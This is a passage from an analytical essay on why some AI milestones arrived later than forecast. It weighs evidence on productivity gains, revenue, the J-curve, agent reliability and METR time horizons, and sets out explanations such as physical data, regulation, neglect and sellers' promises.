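In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The economists disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better information about AI's abilities might not bring their forecasts much closer together. Their median forecast for annual growth to 2030 was 2.5%, half a percentage point above the usual baseline,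 even though they thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), they wrote that companies would need years to redesign their work and train staff. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts toward those rates.

### What companies have gained so far

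Some of the best evidence from ordinary workplaces comes from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, including software development, accounting and customer support. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average and had no detectable effect on pay or hours, and the first version of the study ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

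A 3% time saving is far below what experiments find. Experimenters choose tasks that suit the tool, while a Danish accountant spends much of the week in meetings or on the phone with clients and may forget to use the chatbot. The study is limited by the timing of its surveys, which took place in 2023 and 2024, before companies had useful agents. It also can't determine from pay and hours whether a company produced more, since an employer could keep the whole benefit without changing either.

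Software companies are a good place to look for larger gains because programmers adopted AI early and their output can be tracked publicly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise in proportion.

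With 2.8 times the activity and 1.3 times the releases, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity. Some of the extra work may have improved the programs, but more likely much of it was held up waiting for people to decide what the program should do, review the code and approve the release. The downloads are the most discouraging result for a company that hopes to sell more, though people have only so much use for new software, and a program with one user is still worth having if it saves that person an hour a day.

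If writing code took 30% of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would allow about 24% more releases (1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3/2.8) ≈ 1.24), close to the measured increase of 30%. Even if writing code took no time at all, only 43% more releases would be possible. The same limit applies to radiologists, who do much besides read scans.

Surveys of executives cover many more kinds of company, but the answers are estimates, often by people who approved the spending. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey*, published in January 2026,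 found that 56% of chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% had seen both.

Altman suggested in January 2025 that agents might materially change companies' output that year. These results show that they did not do so at the typical company.

McKinsey's 2026 survey found that 37% of respondents attributed any effect on earnings to AI, the same share as a year earlier, even though many more large companies were scaling agents. The unchanged share is weaker evidence of stalled gains than it appears, because a company whose gain rose from 0.5% to 5% of earnings would count as "any effect" in both years. Competition can also hide gains. If every insurer processes claims more cheaply and cuts its prices, customers benefit and no insurer's earnings rise.

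### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

In summer 2025 many newspapers reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had failed. The source was *The GenAI Divide*, a report from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Its researchers reviewed 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. The participants were not a random sample, and the report describes its figures as only directionally accurate.

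A bigger problem is that the 95% failure rate includes organizations that never ran a pilot. The report found that 60% of organizations had evaluated a custom AI tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, which makes the failure rate 75%. Many ordinary software projects also disappoint their buyers, and the report has no comparison group to show whether 75% is unusual.

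The definition of success was also strict, requiring a lasting effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had noticed. The researchers looked for this effect about six months after the pilot. General-purpose chatbots did much better, and nearly 40% of organizations put them to use. At most of the companies, employees used personal chatbot accounts for work, whether or not the company had bought anything.

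NANDA also had an interest in the result, since the report recommends agents that remember and learn, and the project works on something close to that. None of this shows that most pilots succeeded. Yotzov and colleagues' larger and more representative survey also found few gains and is a much better source for that conclusion.

### Revenue as evidence

The strongest evidence on the other side is customer spending. Amodei says in Clubic's *'It surprised us'* that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew in the first quarter of 2026 at a rate that would multiply them by about 80 in a year, which means they roughly tripled in three months. The company had planned for tenfold annual growth. By the end of July, its annualized revenue was above $65 billion, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (August 2026).

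People rarely keep paying for something they find useless, and businesses are expected to check whether their purchases are useful. Curiosity or fear of missing out could explain one quarter's purchases more easily than large, repeated increases, especially when customers pay by usage. Revenue is also more objective than an executive's estimate of the benefits.

But revenue is a cost to the customer, who gains only what the AI returns beyond that cost. Some customers are start-ups that spend investors' money on AI to sell AI products, so their payments don't show that the final users have benefited.

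AI companies' revenue can grow fast even if their customers' gains are too small to notice. Suppose an employee costs $8,000 a month and an AI subscription costs $100. The subscription pays for itself if it makes the employee 1.25% more productive, but an executive would struggle to see a change that small in the company's accounts. Gains can be just as hard to see in the whole economy. Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue is about 0.2% of US GDP. If all of its customers were American and got benefits worth twice what they paid, the net gain would be only about 0.2% of GDP.

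### The productivity J-curve

A company's measured productivity can also fall during several years of heavy spending on AI before it rises. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, is named for this pattern.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce $20 million of goods a year. It moves ten of them off their usual work for a year to reorganize the business around AI. They clean up old customer records, rewrite procedures and train their colleagues. Output falls to $18 million with the same number of employees, so measured productivity falls by 10%.

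The ten employees have produced something valuable, however. If the company had bought a $2 million machine, statisticians would have counted it as investment. They have no price for a better way of handling complaints, so they record only the wages. If Y is the measured output, U the value of the uncounted investment and L the amount of labor, then

measured productivity = Y / L, and true productivity = (Y + U) / L.

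In the example, Y has fallen by $2 million. If U is worth $2 million, true productivity hasn't changed.

The next year the ten employees return to their usual work, and with the new procedures the company produces $22 million. Measured productivity rises 22%. That exaggerates the improvement, because output is only 10% above where it started and part of the increase is a return on the earlier investment. Growth figures are distorted mainly when uncounted investment is rising or falling quickly. If the company assigned ten people to reorganization every year, its measured productivity would always be too low, but its growth rate would be about right.

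Good evidence from earlier technology supports this pattern. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software would put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level. Research on American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI before ChatGPT found that their productivity tended to fall at first.

The J-curve fits almost any disappointing result, which weakens it as a defense of generative AI. During the dip, a company that wasted its money looks the same as one that invested wisely. The theory is also about reorganization, so it doesn't explain much about a company that bought chatbots for its employees and changed nothing else. To test it, researchers would need to track whether companies that reorganized around AI early eventually outperform similar companies that didn't.

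Some economists think AI has already begun to raise productivity. Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average rate over the previous decade. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reports that Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, now agrees with Brynjolfsson that the national figures include a boost from AI. If AI caused half of the extra growth, its contribution in 2025 was about five times the annual gain in labor productivity that Haskel and Corrado attribute to Acemoglu's forecast.

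A large AI effect on national productivity would be hard to reconcile with most executives reporting no effect, unless a small number of very productive companies account for most of it. National productivity figures also vary from year to year for other reasons. Productivity can rise after a slowdown in hiring, for example, because employers get the same work done with fewer people for a while. Statisticians also revise the figures for years afterwards. Several more years of fast growth, strongest in the industries that use AI most, would be much better evidence that Acemoglu's forecast was too low.

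## What separates the late milestones from the benchmarks that fell early

Forecasts of company-wide gains are hard to meet because AI must change what a company produces or earns. Most of the benchmarks that fell early required only a score. The table compares the nine cases by who made the forecast, when it was due, and whether success meant feasibility, a benchmark score, deployment or an economic effect.

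| Case | Forecast by | Due | Verdict, late 2026 | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the 2016 survey | AI researchers | 2019 to 2024 | Two unmet, one met in part, three undecided | Feasibility |
| Robust image classifiers | Paid forecasters | June 2022 | Met late, in February 2023 | Score |
| Robotaxis | Company executives | 2020 to 2025 | Driverless service met late, promised fleets unmet | Deployment |
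| Household robots | Elon Musk | 2023 to 2026 | Unmet | Deployment |
| Use of ordinary software | Survey respondents, *AI 2027* | August 2025 to April 2026 | Scores early or slightly late; reliable use unmet, but undated | Score |
| Long unattended work | Altman, Aschenbrenner | 2025, end of 2027 | Met in part, not due | Deployment |
| Radiologists | Hinton | October 2021 or 2026 | Better reading met in part, fewer jobs unmet | Feasibility, economic effect |
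| Customer service and programming | Gartner, Amodei | 2026, September 2025 | Savings undecided, 90% of code unmet | Economic effect, deployment |
| Company-wide gains | Goldman Sachs | 2027 and later | Not due | Economic effect |

Some of the contrast with the benchmarks that fell early comes from the last column. A model detected pneumonia better than a panel of radiologists about a year after Hinton's forecast, yet hospitals still can't find enough radiologists. If the forecast had been about a pneumonia benchmark, the milestone would have arrived early.

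But the choice of standard can't be the whole explanation. Forecasters in the same contest predicted scores for robust image classifiers and for the MATH benchmark, and only robust classifiers fell behind the forecast.

### Reliability and accumulated errors

A system that is right 99% of the time will score about 99% on a test with 100 separate questions. If the same system has to get 100 steps right in a row to finish one job, it will finish about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% accuracy per step, it will finish about 90% of the time.

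Fixing mistakes helps an agent as much as avoiding them. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, but notices and fixes nine out of ten, finishes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. An agent that makes a mistake on 0.1% of its steps and fixes none finishes at the same rate.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

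S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon then works like a radioactive half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour one. That would explain why an agent that can do the shorter task often can't do the longer one, even though the longer task may look like two of the shorter ones.

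The model also predicts how much shorter the horizon should be at higher success rates. The 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, agents would do tasks of a given length 99% of the time about four years after they could do them half the time. At the more recent pace of four months per doubling, the wait would be about two years.

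The measured gap is wider than the model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of only 9%. (METR later raised the longer figure to 320 minutes, using a larger set of tasks.)

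Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that this curve has a second number, k. In the same notation as before, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The risk of failure is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. For every AI model tested, k was below 1, mostly around 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37. At k = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 15% of the 50% horizon.

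The 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 would correspond to a k of about 0.48, between the values for the other agents and for people. Ord had expected a value like that, but the fitted k was close to the other agents'. He was puzzled and suggested that there may be too little data on any one model.

Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in an agent's success rate could move its 80% horizon a long way, so the 27-minute figure may not mean much.

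A falling risk of failure could mean that an agent that starts well has understood the task and is unlikely to fail later. Ord pointed out in 2025 that it could also mean that METR's tasks vary in difficulty. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the runs that last longer are mostly on easy tasks, and the average risk falls even if the risk within each task is constant.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that its success depends more on the task than on chance. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had even odds, all six would have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks, compared with about two-thirds for GPT-5.

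Accumulated slips therefore explain fewer of the failures on long tasks than the 100-step arithmetic suggests. Greater care would help an agent with tasks it sometimes completes, but an agent that fails a task in all six attempts probably lacks some ability the task requires.

Reliability matters a great deal for several of the late milestones. A robotaxi company has to match human drivers, who rarely make fatal mistakes. Mistakes by household robots and office agents can do more damage than a wrong answer on a mathematics test. StarCraft doesn't fit this explanation, because the milestone required AI to beat the best players only half the time.

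### Physical work and scarce data

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that computers could easily do some things that people find hard, such as playing checkers or doing well on intelligence tests, but did poorly at things a one-year-old can do, such as recognizing objects and moving around. This is known as *Moravec's paradox*. Moravec argued that evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so they now feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and people aren't especially good at it.

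The paradox fits the contrast between laundry and the Putnam competition well. Second Thoughts considered many possible AI milestones and concluded that only those two met all its conditions for a good one. AI reached the Putnam milestone decades early but still has not reached the laundry milestone.

However, the paradox now holds up poorly as a general rule. Ordinary classifiers label more than 99% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and a humanoid robot has reportedly run a half marathon faster than any man. The paradox still holds mainly for skilled use of the hands. It also covers only tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and leaves out the many that are easy or hard for both.

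The shortage of recorded robot movements is a more specific explanation, and practice with physical robots is also slow. According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned from 971,000 human games of StarCraft and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Ten thousand robots practicing for ten hours a day would need more than 14 years to get that much experience, and they would break many objects in the process.

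A lack of data is a poorer explanation for the delay in robotaxis. Tesla can collect driving data from millions of customers' cars, yet it operates a much smaller driverless service than Waymo. The data may include too few of the strange events that cause trouble, such as a pallet sticking out of a delivery truck, but more ordinary driving would add few of those.

Robust image classification is the clearest exception. It involves no physical work, and researchers have trained classifiers on tens of millions of synthetic images, yet progress was slower than forecast.

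### Answers that a program can check

AI companies improve models on mathematics and programming partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. This works best when marking takes little time and computing power, and when the model can't easily get a high mark without solving the problem.

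A program can check a numerical answer against the correct one in a fraction of a second, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

In November 2026, METR tested some work of this kind in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They continued to improve exponentially on some other tasks.

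Real work differs from METR's original tasks in other ways. According to METR's own list, which Witkin cites in *Against the METR graph*, the tasks involve no other agents to work with, few limits on resources, and few penalties for a single mistake. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

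OpenAI's measurements of its staff's work give some idea of the gap's size. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents completed research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If these tasks follow the same kind of curve as METR's, agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work was roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Agents reached two hours on METR's tasks around mid-2025, so by this estimate they were more than a year behind on real research.

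The growth was respectable at about 2.6 times in seven months, though doubling every four months would have given about 3.4 times. Naam (2026) is more pessimistic in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, and that the gap was widening. The two calculations use different success rates and cover different months, so both could be right. OpenAI also estimated the percentages itself, and a researcher may step in to help an agent that would have succeeded alone.

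Agents' success rates on different types of work fit poorly with the idea that AI first learns tasks that can be checked automatically. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks. Yet engineers can test code automatically, and nobody has an automatic test for a good project update. Perhaps updates are easier because a colleague will understand one even if a sentence is clumsy, while new code has to work with everything the company has already built.

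Games are the most obvious exception to this explanation. Every game has a score or a winner, yet the StarCraft milestone has been only partly met, and the Angry Birds and 20-minute Atari milestones are undecided. The Atari milestone was hard because it limited practice to 20 minutes, which removed most of the benefit of automatic scoring. Robust image classification doesn't fit either, since a program can generate millions of images altered to fool a classifier and score the answers.

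### Law, liability and reorganization

A technology can work well for years before it changes an industry. Brooks thinks many people mistakenly assume that new research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at the same speed.

He gives SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as an example of unusually fast deployment, with growth of 38% a year for eight years. Waymo's fleet has recently grown by about 90% a year, though for a much shorter time. If its growth slowed to 38% a year, Waymo would have the 20,000 cars in its 2018 plan around the start of 2032, about ten years late.

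The best-known account of slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the paper, "normal" means that people and institutions will determine how quickly AI changes the world, as they did with earlier technologies. The term includes major technologies such as electricity and the internet.

The paper distinguishes between inventing a method, developing products, the early use of those products, and the slower adaptation of organizations to them. In slides based on the paper, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as a product, and people making simple apps for themselves as early use. He also notes a big gap between models and products, so tests of a model don't establish whether a product built on it is useful.

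Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind technical ability because of institutional, organizational and regulatory limits. Radiology has fit that expectation so far, because payment and insurance rules keep doctors involved.

Companies that buy generative AI face fewer legal limits, but they need time to reorganize, and their measured productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern called the J-curve. Adoption doesn't always take decades, even in an industry where mistakes can kill people. Waymo's paid robotaxi rides grew roughly tenfold in about two years.

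The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology, because a technology could spread slowly for years and still end up unlike anything before it. However, the essay says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether work will be unrecognizable by 2035.

That seems logically right, and most of their explanation for the late milestones still holds, because a slow start is enough to miss a date of 2025, regardless of what happens in 2045.

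Adoption limits are often responses to unreliable technology. California suspended Cruise after a crash, and China stopped issuing licenses after Baidu's cars froze in the streets. Treating regulation and reliability as separate causes can therefore count the same failure twice.

Slow adoption can't explain any delay in the 2016 survey tasks, because those forecasts were about when the tasks would become feasible. For example, no law prevents a laboratory from building a robot that assembles LEGO.

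### Tasks that few people worked on

Lack of effort is the most plausible explanation for Angry Birds and one of the better ones for the 20-minute Atari task. It may also explain some of the slow progress on robust image classifiers since 2024.

Effort and progress affect each other, though. Investors tend to leave fields where progress is slow, and researchers choose problems they think they can solve. A problem that looks neglected may therefore have become neglected because it was difficult, as probably happened with robust image classification.

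Neglect can't explain all the late milestones, because robotaxis have received heavy spending. It also doesn't explain household robots well, now that investors are putting so much money into humanoids.

### Sellers and disinterested forecasters

Some milestones may be late only because someone selling the technology gave an early date. All six of the robotaxi promises are unmet, and so are the Optimus targets Musk set that have come due. By contrast, AI researchers' 2016 forecasts were about right overall as of early 2023.

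Groups of forecasters with no stake in the outcome are sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too cautious. In the contest that included robust image classification, they overestimated progress on one benchmark and underestimated it on three. The milestones that arrive later than they forecast need less explanation than the broken promises, because some milestones will arrive after even a well-calibrated forecaster's median date.

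Sellers sometimes forecast too low. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than the company had planned. But Anthropic used that plan to decide how much computing power to buy, so an overestimate would have lost it money, whereas a company risks very little by publicly promising a million robotaxis.

Hinton is harder to classify, because he overstated the speed of change despite having no radiology product to sell. The forecast for robust image classifiers fits this pattern least well, because the forecasters were paid for accuracy and gave probabilities, yet the result was below their median.

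### Which combinations fit best

No single explanation covers all nine cases, but a few pairs cover most of them:

- Household robots are late mainly because physical practice is expensive and a chore has many steps that can go wrong. Musk's early dates made the delay look longer.
- Robotaxis combine a very high standard of reliability with sellers' promises. Permits slowed them further, mostly after failures.
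- Office software and long unattended work suffer from unreliability and from the lack of cheap checks on messy tasks.
- Adoption limits are most important for radiologists' jobs and company-wide gains. In both, AI speeds up only part of the work.
- Neglect and narrowly worded conditions explain the games in the 2016 survey, but not laundry.

Customer service and programming fit this pattern less well. AI already does a large share of the work at some companies, so those forecasts missed mainly because they generalized from a few enthusiastic companies or promised savings that nobody can measure.

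The early benchmarks can't show which explanation matters most. FrontierMath, for example, is digital, has answers that a program can check, allows occasional mistakes, needs no regulator's permission, and attracted a great deal of effort. Any one of those advantages might have been enough for it to fall early.

Cases with both advantages and disadvantages are more informative. The half marathon was physical, but robots could practice balance in simulation and anyone could time the result. The port of Bun was a very long job, but existing tests caught many of the agents' mistakes. Both suggest that easy practice and checking can overcome the difficulties of physical work or long tasks. Robust image classification was also easy to practice and check but still came late, probably because an attacker needs to find only one change that works. It is the best evidence among the nine that requiring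 worst-case reliability can delay a milestone by itself.

These are only nine cases, chosen because they seemed late. Six explanations, each either present or absent, make 64 possible combinations, so it's easy to find one that fits nine results. A better test would start with a list fixed in advance, such as the 32 tasks from 2016. People who didn't know the outcomes would rate each task on traits such as how much reliability and physical work it requires and how easy the results are to check. Researchers would then see whether the ratings predicted which tasks came late.
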